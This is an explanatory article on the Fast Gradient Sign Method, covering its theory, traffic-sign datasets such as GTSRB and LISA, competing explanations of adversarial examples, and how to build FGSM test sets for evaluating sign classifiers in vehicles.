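# Fast Gradient Sign Method images as tests for safety-critical image classifiers

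## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and traffic-sign datasets

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Many cars use one to read traffic signs. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which dates from 2014, alters a picture so slightly that a person would still label it correctly, but the classifier often mislabels it. Test engineers can use FGSM to make a harder copy of an ordinary test set, then compare the classifier's scores on the original and altered photographs. Anyone running or judging such a test needs to know what the method changes and where the photographs come from.

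### From picture to probabilities

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A stop sign cropped from a video frame and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), uses images of the same size. Software often rescales the numbers before the classifier receives them. Dividing by 255 puts them between 0 and 1. Many programs then subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation, which gives "normalised" values, some of them negative. The picture is the same on all three scales, but the same change to a pixel is a different number on each.

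The classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The simplest kind multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and does this once per class to give each class a score. A neural network stacks many such layers with simple non-linear functions between them, and also produces one score per class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose there are only three classes and the stop sign gets a score of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit 30" and 1 for "yield". The probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier's output is "stop".

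Training minimises the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label low probability. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. It is 0.17 for the stop sign above, and would be 2.3 if the probability of "stop" dropped to 0.10. Counting errors would give an optimiser no slope to follow, because the final label stays fixed under small changes and then jumps. Course notes from Duke University describe the softmax score as a "relaxation" of the label for this purpose, meaning a smooth substitute for a yes-or-no outcome.

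That slope is the gradient. During training, software uses backpropagation to compute how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Backpropagation can also compute slopes for the image. The stop sign image has 3,072 numbers, and the slope for each is the rate at which the loss would change if that number increased while the others stayed the same. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

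### Adversarial examples and the terms for describing them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still label it correctly. For example, someone might nudge the 3,072 numbers that make up a picture of a stop sign so that the classifier returns "speed limit 30", even though the picture still plainly shows a stop sign. The definition requires that a person would still label the input correctly because enough editing can turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed-limit sign, and then the classifier's new answer is right.

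Researchers set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel value may change. It limits the perturbation's max norm, the largest absolute change to any value in the image. With ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a value of 200 can become anything from 192 to 208, and all 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 RGB image can change at once. The same budget is about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, and about 0.125 if the software also divides by a standard deviation of 0.25, so the size of the attack is unclear if a report gives ε without its scale.

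*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, justified the max norm by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image already discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not change its output when no value has moved by more than that. This argument covers only very small perturbation budgets (ε). For handwritten digits, the paper used ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, which it justified by noting that people can still read the digits easily. For a 32-pixel speed-limit sign, a person has to look at the perturbed images to check whether the sign is still readable at a given budget.

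Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attack uses full access to the model's weights and gradients. A manufacturer testing its own classifier has this access, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for analysing white-box attacks. An outsider usually lacks it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, note that commercial sign-recognition systems are closed-source by default. The outsider can still train a substitute model, compute an altered stop sign on it, and show the sign to the real system. Using an attack computed on one model against another is called a transfer attack. Test teams can run one unintentionally by testing this year's classifier on FGSM images made for last year's, which is usually a weaker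 test than a white-box attack.

### The slow search of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image and a wrong label chosen in advance, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They measured the size of the change by Euclidean length, which adds up change over the whole image, whereas the max norm measures only the single largest change. Because an exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, they approximated one by using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They also searched over the weighting.

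The method worked on every image they tried, in networks trained on handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and YouTube frames. They got AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, to label unrelated photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or less than two steps on a 0-to-255 scale.

They also found that the altered images partly transferred from one network to another. They split a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits into halves and trained networks on each. Altered test images that fooled one network every time produced a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.1% on the unaltered images. When they enlarged the alterations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%. Biggio and colleagues independently developed gradient-based attacks in the same year, and NIST traces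 adversarial examples for simple spam filters back to 2004.

The 2013 method required a lot of computation because it ran a separate optimisation, with many gradient calculations, for each image. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to feed adversarial examples back into training, which requires new examples as the network's weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues judged the method too slow for this to be practical. They replaced it with FGSM, which calculates the gradient once per image and changes each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.

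### Where the classifier sits in a vehicle

A classifier in a car is one stage in a chain. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015) describe a typical chain in *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*. A camera captures a frame, a detector finds the regions that contain signs, and the classifier assigns each region a type. Because the camera films the same sign many times as the car approaches, a further stage groups the detections so that each physical sign counts once, and several frames can then contribute to the final label. The result goes to a dashboard display or, in more automated vehicles, to a planner, the software that decides whether to brake. Some systems use one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which locate and label objects in a single pass.

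Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of camera-based sign recognition in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They list collisions at intersections among the consequences of a missed stop sign. Cars have less backup for reading signs than for detecting obstacles. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that only the camera can read a sign, so LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, cannot make up for a mistake. A stored map helps to some extent, though Møgelmose and colleagues observe that it fails where conditions change, such as at road works.

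In the usual test, FGSM alters the cropped array after detection and just before the classifier runs. The test does not involve the camera, the detector or the grouping over frames, so the resulting error rate measures only the classifier.

### GTSRB and LISA

Most published attacks on sign classifiers use one of two public datasets. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) comes from a 2011 competition, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe in *Man vs. Computer*. The LISA dataset is named after the Laboratory for Intelligent and Safe Automobiles in San Diego, and the figures for it below come from UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* page.

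| | GTSRB | LISA (original release) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | About 10 hours of daytime driving video, Germany, 2010 | Video from vehicles in Southern California |
| Classes | 43 | 47 |
| Contents | 51,840 cropped images, one sign each | 7,855 marked signs on 6,610 full frames |
| Official test set | 12,630 images | None |
| Size in pixels | 15×15 to 222×193 | 6×6 to 167×168 |
| Colour | Colour | Part colour, part greyscale |

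The GTSRB test set contains 12,630 images but only about 421 physical signs. Stallkamp and colleagues kept exactly 30 images of each sign, taken as the car drove towards it, and put all 30 in either the training set or the test set. One over-exposed right-of-way sign produced more than 15% of the winning system's errors. Because the images are not independent, a margin of error that treats them as 12,630 separate draws will be too narrow. A tester cannot easily correct it, because the organisers shuffled the test images and did not release information about which ones show the same sign. Speed-limit signs make up about a third of the data, and the official score counts every mistake equally.

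It is hard to know which LISA images a paper used, because the full frames need cropping before a classifier can use them, many classes are rare, and researchers make their own selections. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, kept the 6,834 images in the 16 most common classes and split them 80/20. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) used the 16 classes with the best picture quality and ran its attacks on a test set of 40 stop signs, so each image accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the result. LISA-CNN, a small network used throughout this literature, scored 98.69% in the 2019 paper and 99.71% in the 2024 one. It scored 91% in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), where it first appeared.

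In that 2017 paper, Eykholt and colleagues also replaced GTSRB's stop-sign class with American images from LISA, because they had no German stop signs for their physical experiments. Møgelmose and colleagues note that the two designs are identical, but the LISA images come from Californian footage, so a network might learn to recognise differences between the cameras' images as well as the sign itself. This could affect the stop-sign results for "GTSRB-CNN", the network Eykholt and colleagues trained on the mixed dataset.

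Neither dataset covers bad conditions well. GTSRB is daytime video, and the makers of LISA advise anyone interested in adverse weather to look elsewhere.

### What test accuracy leaves open

Classifiers are very accurate on ordinary traffic-sign images. The winning system of the GTSRB competition labelled 99.46% of the test set correctly, compared with 98.84% for the average human participant. In the 2024 comparison, a network with fewer than a million weights reached 99.43% accuracy on GTSRB and 99.85% on LISA.

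Test accuracy estimates how often the classifier will be right on further images from the same source. (Images from other roads, seasons or cameras involve a separate problem called natural distribution shift.) It gives very little information about images that differ only slightly from each test image. In the 32-by-32 stop sign image, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, each of the 3,072 values can take 17 settings, from 8 below to 8 above. That allows roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 images that almost anyone would call the same picture, and the accuracy test includes only one of them.

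People accepted this because they assumed smoothness, meaning that a classifier that is right about an image will also be right about everything very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail at points where such data almost never fall.

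It is still puzzling that a network can be right 99% of the time and yet have an error close to practically every image. Szegedy and colleagues suggested this may be because the misclassified images are extremely improbable, so test sets hardly ever include one, but are scattered so densely that one lies close to almost any image, much as there is a fraction arbitrarily close to any number. They did not know how often such images occur. If this explanation is even roughly right, collecting more photographs of stop signs will not reveal these errors, and testers have to search for them deliberately using the gradient.

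## How the Fast Gradient Sign Method changes a classifier's answer

FGSM turns an image x into an altered image x' with one formula:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ is the classifier's weights, and y is the correct label. ∇x J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one slope per pixel value. The sign function turns a positive slope into +1, a negative slope into −1 and a zero slope into 0. Almost every pixel value therefore moves up or down by the full perturbation budget, ε.

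### Why the sign gives the best step

An attacker wants the change η (eta) that raises the loss most while no pixel value moves by more than ε. No formula gives the exact answer for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues got around this by treating the loss near x as a straight-line function of the pixel values:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

The numbers g₁ to gₙ are the slopes in the gradient, and η₁ to ηₙ are the changes to the pixel values. The max-norm limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can choose each change independently. Since η₁ can be anywhere between −ε and ε, the product η₁g₁ is largest when η₁ has size ε and the same sign as g₁. The same is true for every other pixel value, which gives η = ε · sign(g). The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the slopes.

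The size of a slope has no effect on how far a pixel value moves. A value with a slope of 0.0001 moves as far as one with a slope of 0.5, because the max norm limits the change to each value separately. A limit on Euclidean length would apply to all the changes combined, so the best step would follow the gradient itself, with larger changes where the slopes are steeper. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists that version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. Its ε measures a different quantity, so the two methods' ε values are not comparable.

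For logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, FGSM finds the change that raises the loss most within the budget. Logistic regression computes a score, w·x + b, from the image x, the weights w and a constant b, and the loss depends on the image only through that score. FGSM shifts the score in the wrong direction by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the largest shift the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

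For a deep network the method is only approximate, because the slopes change as the image changes. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The scores of a network built from linear layers and ReLUs are exactly linear within any region of image space where no unit switches on or off, but the slopes jump at the region's boundaries. If a pixel's slope changes sign halfway through the step, FGSM pushes that pixel the wrong way for the second half.

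### A toy classifier with 3,072 weights

Suppose a linear classifier separates stop signs from all other signs. It multiplies each of an image's 3,072 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. It then adds up the results and labels the image a stop sign if the total is above zero. The tester sets ε to 8/255, or about 0.031.

To attack a stop sign, FGSM lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight and raises every pixel value that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, off the score. Together the 3,072 changes take off about 0.96, if no pixel value runs into the ends of its range. A stop sign that started with a score of 0.6 ends at −0.36, and the classifier no longer answers "stop", although no pixel value has moved by more than 8 grey levels out of 255. (Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.)

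In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The same formula gives the ε needed to change the classifier's answer for a particular image. A stop sign with a score of 2 needs ε = 2 / (0.01 × 3,072), which is about 0.065, or 17 grey levels. The classifier would get that image right in a test at 8 levels and wrong in a test at 17. The measured error rate therefore depends on the tester's choice of ε as well as on the classifier.

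### One gradient step on a stop sign

The three-class example from the previous section had scores of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit 30" and 1 for "yield". It works the same way, except that its slopes change along the step.

Backpropagation starts at the scores. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to each score equals the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. The three slopes are about −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, so the loss rises if the score for "stop" falls or if either of the others rises. Backpropagation then uses these slopes to work back through the layers and calculate a slope for each pixel value. Suppose a red value of 200 on the face of the sign has a slope of −0.02, and a blue value of 31 in the background has a slope of 0.0004. With ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the red value becomes 192 and the blue value becomes 39.

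Suppose also that the 3,072 absolute slopes add up to 11.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. The straight-line approximation then predicts a rise in loss of 11.2 × 8/255, or about 0.35. The tester runs the altered image through the classifier and gets scores of 2.6, 3.1 and 1.2. The probability of "stop" has dropped from 0.84 to 0.35, and "speed limit 30" has reached 0.57. The loss has risen by 0.89, from 0.17 to 1.06, which is far more than predicted because cross-entropy gets steeper as the correct label becomes less probable. The error in the prediction does not affect the attack, which uses only the signs of the slopes.

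FGSM changes the image to increase the classifier's loss for the correct label, without targeting any particular wrong label. The classifier's answer is whichever class then scores highest, which in this case was "speed limit 30".

### The attack results of 2014

The best-known FGSM image is an altered photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled the original correctly and the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, which they describe as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. The change was therefore about one grey level. On a 0-to-1 scale, the same ε would be nearly two grey levels.

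The panda is one picture. The same paper gives error rates over whole test sets:

| Model | Test images | ε | Error rate on FGSM images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST digits | 0.25 (0-to-1 scale) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST digits | 0.25 (0-to-1 scale) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST digits | 0.25 (0-to-1 scale) | 55.4% | 1.2% |
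| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 (preprocessed values) | 87.15% | 96.6% |

MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. An RBF unit responds only to inputs close to a stored template, so an RBF network assigns low confidence to unfamiliar inputs. The RBF network made many errors on Fast Gradient Sign Method images, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. Rejecting low-confidence answers would have caught nearly all of its errors but missed most of the maxout network's.

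These figures are mainly of historical interest. An ε of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, eight times the budget in the toy example, and it suits digits because their pixels are nearly all black or white. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the original pixel range. None of the networks in the table was defended against the attack. The results showed that one step that takes little compute could defeat very different models, but they are a poor guide to the error rate of a present-day sign classifier at 8 grey levels.

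Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether averaging over several networks would protect against the attack. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

### Targeted steps, random starts and repeated steps

The basic step has several variants, and test reports often use their names imprecisely. In the formulas below, t is the wrong label the attacker wants the classifier to give, and α (alpha) is a step size smaller than ε.

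| Variant | What it does | Gradient calculations per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y)) | 1 |
| Targeted step | x − ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, t)) | 1 |
| Least-likely-class step | Targeted step, with t the class the model rates least probable | 1 |
| Random start (R+FGSM) | Random move of size α, then a gradient step of size ε − α | 1 |
| Basic iterative method | Many steps of size α from the original image, never further than ε from it | 1 per step |
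| PGD | The same, usually from a random point within the budget | 1 per step |

A targeted step has a minus sign because it lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the right one. This lets a tester check for a particular confusion, such as a stop sign read as a priority-road sign. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the least-likely class as a target because ImageNet has many similar classes, and plain FGSM can produce uninteresting mistakes between them. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make the classifier mistake a dog for an aeroplane. GTSRB has the same problem on a smaller scale. Turning "speed limit 70" into "speed limit 80" is easier than turning it into "stop".

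A random start helps when the gradient at the original image is misleading, for instance because the loss is almost flat there. The attack first changes each pixel value by a small random amount, then calculates the gradient at the new point. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) cover this version as R+FGSM in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. The random change must count toward the limit ε, otherwise the final image may differ from the original by more than ε.

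Repeating the step corrects the main weakness of FGSM on deep networks, which is that it uses the slopes at the starting point for the whole distance. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write the PGD update as:

x(k+1) = Π( x(k) + α · sign(∇x J(θ, x(k), y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which under a max-norm limit means clipping. With ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel value that starts at 200 might go to 202, 204 and 206, turn back to 204 when its slope changes sign, and then rise again. Clipping keeps the value between 192 and 208. The basic iterative method and max-norm PGD differ only in their starting point, so a report should give the starting point, the number of steps and the step size as well as the method's name.

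Repeated steps can be much more effective than FGSM's single step. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for every budget from 2 to 32 grey levels. Larger budgets probably added little because FGSM follows slopes measured at the original image, which are a poor guide 32 grey levels away. Repeated steps toward the least likely class produced errors on more than 99% of images.

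### The linear explanation

A tester can run any of these attacks without knowing why classifiers make these errors. The cause matters for interpreting the result because it affects whether a different design or more photographs would remove the errors, and whether the same weakness also causes mistakes on unaltered images.

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that errors are densely scattered among a classifier's possible inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this explanation and proposed that the errors arise as they do in the toy linear classifier, where many tiny changes to a high-dimensional input, each in the right direction, add up to a large change in the score. They argued that deep networks share this weakness because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train.

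"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes these errors to the classifier's nearly linear behavior, and its main evidence is that an attack derived from a linear approximation works at all. It also reports a test that varied ε over a wide range, including negative values, for one handwritten 4. The class scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answers persisted across wide ranges, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors occur in isolated pockets. Under this explanation, attacks transfer between models because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change in the same direction harms them all. When a deep maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. An RBF network agreed with the maxout network only 54.3% of the time.

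Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument about dimensions because adding inputs increases the score itself as well as the attack's effect on it. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by more than 50, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool them looked equally strong.

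They also built a case with no adversarial examples. In both classes, the left half of the image was random noise. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turned the right half grey and then white, which produced a real member of the other class.

The toy classifier supports part of each side's argument. If all its weights were positive and the pixel values averaged 0.5, the pixels would contribute about 15 to the score, and a shift of 0.96 would seldom change the answer. The answer for the stop sign changed because the positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled, leaving a score of only 0.6. High dimension makes the shift possible, but it doesn't explain why real classifiers have such small margins.

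*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its FGSM version in deep networks and found that it crosses many linear regions, more than lines in random directions do. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out strict linearity, but FGSM only needs most slopes to keep their signs, which they can do even along a path that crosses many regions. Salvatore and colleagues raise another difficulty, that the linear account does not easily explain why PGD works so much better than FGSM. If the loss were truly linear, one full step would be the best attack, and PGD's further steps would gain nothing.

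### Boundaries that run close to the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real photographs fill only a tiny part of image space, like a thin sheet within the space of all possible lists of 3,072 numbers. A classifier's boundary has to cross this sheet between the stop signs and the speed-limit signs. Training barely constrains the boundary away from the sheet, so the boundary can tilt until it is almost parallel to the sheet. A small move off the sheet then crosses the boundary.

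Tilting a linear classifier's boundary along a direction in which the images barely vary hardly affects test accuracy. In one example, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle along the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, although it greatly shortens the distance from a typical image to the boundary. In experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation, meaning a weak penalty on large weights, allowed more tilting. On the boundary-tilting view, the strongest adversarial examples are a form of overfitting.

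There is less evidence for deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training, removes the tilt. The paper reports that attacks on networks trained this way stayed closer to the sheet of natural images, which is consistent with the conjecture.

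*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) gives a related account of how the boundary moves during training. In a fast first phase, the boundary moves close to the sheet of training images. In a slower second phase, it develops shallow dimples, each just deep enough to put nearby training images on the correct side. Every image is then close to the boundary, and the shortest path across it leads off the sheet. This explains why successful perturbations are so small and why they look like noise rather than the class the classifier mistakes the image for. Shamir and Melamed report supporting experiments on synthetic data and natural images. Salvatore and colleagues object to accounts of this kind, arguing that adversarial examples also exist on the sheet, so moving off it cannot be the whole explanation.

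### Features, not bugs

Explanations based on decision boundaries suggest that many perturbations exploit directions with little or no useful information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the perturbations contain real evidence about the class that people don't see.

A feature here means any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does so after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed. A useful feature that fails this test is called "non-robust". For example, stop signs in a dataset might share a faint texture around the white letters. Training a network to maximise accuracy encourages it to use that texture, but a change of 8 grey levels can erase the texture or add it to another sign.

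To test this, they gave each training image a new label at random, then altered the image slightly so that an existing network classified it as the new label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a fresh network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

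Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement showing that only a small amount of the accuracy came from visible features of the new class that the alterations might have leaked into the pictures. They also ran a stricter version in which a fixed rule set the new label from the old one, so that all the dogs might become cats. A network that relied on visible features would then choose the wrong class at test time and do worse than chance. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10. This is the strongest experiment in the debate, because it is hard to see how a network could learn to recognise real cats from perturbations that contain no information about cats.

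Ilyas and colleagues note that their result does not show that all adversarial examples work this way. They cite examples built by Nakkiran that do not exploit such features and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. If an FGSM test set contains both kinds, retraining the sign classifier may remove some errors while others return in every version.

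### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there was no consensus on the cause. In recent papers, researchers have proposed new explanations and tried to connect the older ones.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. This interference stays small for an ordinary image, which activates few features at once. An attacker can slightly change many overlapping features together so that the interference adds up, much as thousands of tiny pixel changes add up in the toy classifier.

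In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made the networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only that robust versions had less superposition by an indirect measure. They could not change superposition directly in a real network to test whether its robustness would change. In ResNet18's last group of layers, FGSM images activated about 2% more features than clean images, while PGD images activated 2.8 times as many. They take this as a sign that PGD's repeated steps make better use of interference deep in the network.

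*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this to the features account. In an artificial dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, leaving fewer features to fit into the same space. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because the setup nearly guaranteed that attacks would overwhelm the weak features. Elimadi made the strong features 30 times larger and limited the attack's size to a fraction of the whole input's size.

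Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They estimated how many independent directions a class's region varies in, where the region is all the inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 directions out of a possible 3,072. Natural photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 by the same measure. If the region for "cat" nearly fills image space, every picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer directions resisted attack better, though even the most robust ones still had about 250. This is a correlation, and adversarial training may shrink the regions as a side effect of whatever makes a network robust.

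In *Natural Jammers* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features also sometimes mislead a classifier on unaltered images, which are most of what a car's camera sees. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network was more accurate overall, but it misclassified 2,140 photographs (4.3%) that the adversarially trained one classified correctly. Removing fine detail from those photographs corrected the ordinary network's answer in up to 31.8% of cases.

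Part of that recovery may be a selection effect. The ordinary network got all 2,140 photographs wrong by definition, so any change to them could only raise its score. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges, 738 photographs left the group and 873 others joined it. Many of these may be borderline pictures whose answer flips with any small change.

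## Generating an FGSM test set step by step

A tester can build an FGSM test set without settling why the images cause errors. It requires a trained classifier, labelled photographs and about a dozen lines of code. A mistake in the code rarely stops the program. More often, the program finishes and prints a plausible but wrong score.

The pseudocode below starts from 8-bit images and gives ε in grey levels, on the 0-to-255 scale.

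```
put the model in evaluation mode       # normalisation is part of the model
for each test image, with its true label:
    x = image / 255                    # values now run from 0 to 1
    g = gradient of loss(model(x), label) with respect to x
    for eps in 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16:      # grey levels
        altered = clip(x + (eps / 255) * sign(g), 0, 1)
        save round(altered * 255) as an 8-bit PNG file
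        reload the file, divide by 255, run the model on it
        record eps, true label, new label, confidence
               and the largest pixel change
```

The gradient does not depend on ε, so each photograph needs only one gradient calculation for all six budgets. The GTSRB test set therefore requires 12,630 gradient calculations and 75,780 saved images, a small job for one graphics card. Free Python libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Foolbox and Torchattacks implement the attack but leave several other steps to the user.

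### Fixing the model

In training mode, dropout layers switch off randomly chosen units, and batch normalisation layers rescale each image's values using averages over the whole batch. A classifier can therefore label the same stop sign differently on two runs, or when the sign is batched with different images. Evaluation mode prevents this, but PyTorch users have to switch it on by calling `eval()`. Amazon's automatic code checker has a rule, *Pytorch miss call to eval*, that flags scripts that omit the call. The gradient functions in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox use evaluation mode unless the user asks for training mode.

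An unstable model also makes saved images unreliable. Foolbox's *FAQ*, written for an older version of the library, gives two main reasons why an adversarial image may fail to fool the classifier on a second run: the preprocessing differs between the attack and the re-test, or the model is not deterministic. Tiny differences in floating-point sums can also change the predicted class of an image that lies almost exactly on the decision boundary.

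Some classifiers are random by design. In *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers*, Khan, Chowdhury and Khan (2022) built a classifier for LISA images that randomly crops and resizes each picture as part of its defence. Evaluation mode may not turn this randomness off, so the tester should classify each altered image several times and report the average. The attack should also average its gradient over several passes through the random model, as in a version of PGD that Kim (2020) describes in *Torchattacks*.

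### Choosing images and labels

The tester can attack every photograph or only those that the classifier already gets right. Attacking only the correct ones isolates the effect of the attack, but it gives each classifier a different test set that leaves out its hardest signs. Attacking every photograph keeps the test set the same for all models. If the tester also records each model's answers on the unaltered photographs, the results for the correct subset are easy to extract later.

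According to its FAQ, the older version of Foolbox did not attack images that the model already misclassified and returned them unchanged, with a distance of 0. This makes sense when the goal is to find the smallest change that causes an error, but it means that an "FGSM test set" saved from the output contains some unmodified images.

FGSM also needs a label to push away from, which can be the true label or the model's own prediction. These differ only for photographs that the model misclassifies. Suppose the model classifies a blurred "speed limit 80" sign as "speed limit 60". With the true label, FGSM makes "80" even less probable. With the predicted label, it makes "60" less probable, and the next candidate may well be "80", so the attack can correct the mistake. If clean accuracy is 85% and this happens to one in five of the misclassified images, using the predicted label inflates robust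 accuracy by three percentage points.

For a test set, the true label is the better choice, but the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses true labels only if the user passes them. Otherwise it uses the model's predictions to avoid "label leaking", in which a model trained on FGSM images learns to predict the correct label from the perturbation.

### Setting ε and its scale

To convert a change in normalised values back to the 0-to-1 scale, multiply it by the standard deviation. A change of 0.10 on images normalised with a standard deviation of 0.5 is therefore 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. Multiplying by 255 gives 12.75, or about 13 grey levels. The same "ε = 0.10" has very different effects on other scales:

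| Scale of the values to which the software adds 0.10 | Change in grey levels |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 0.1 |
| Normalised, standard deviation 0.25 | 6.4 |
| Normalised, standard deviation 0.5 | 12.75 |
| 0 to 1 | 25.5 |

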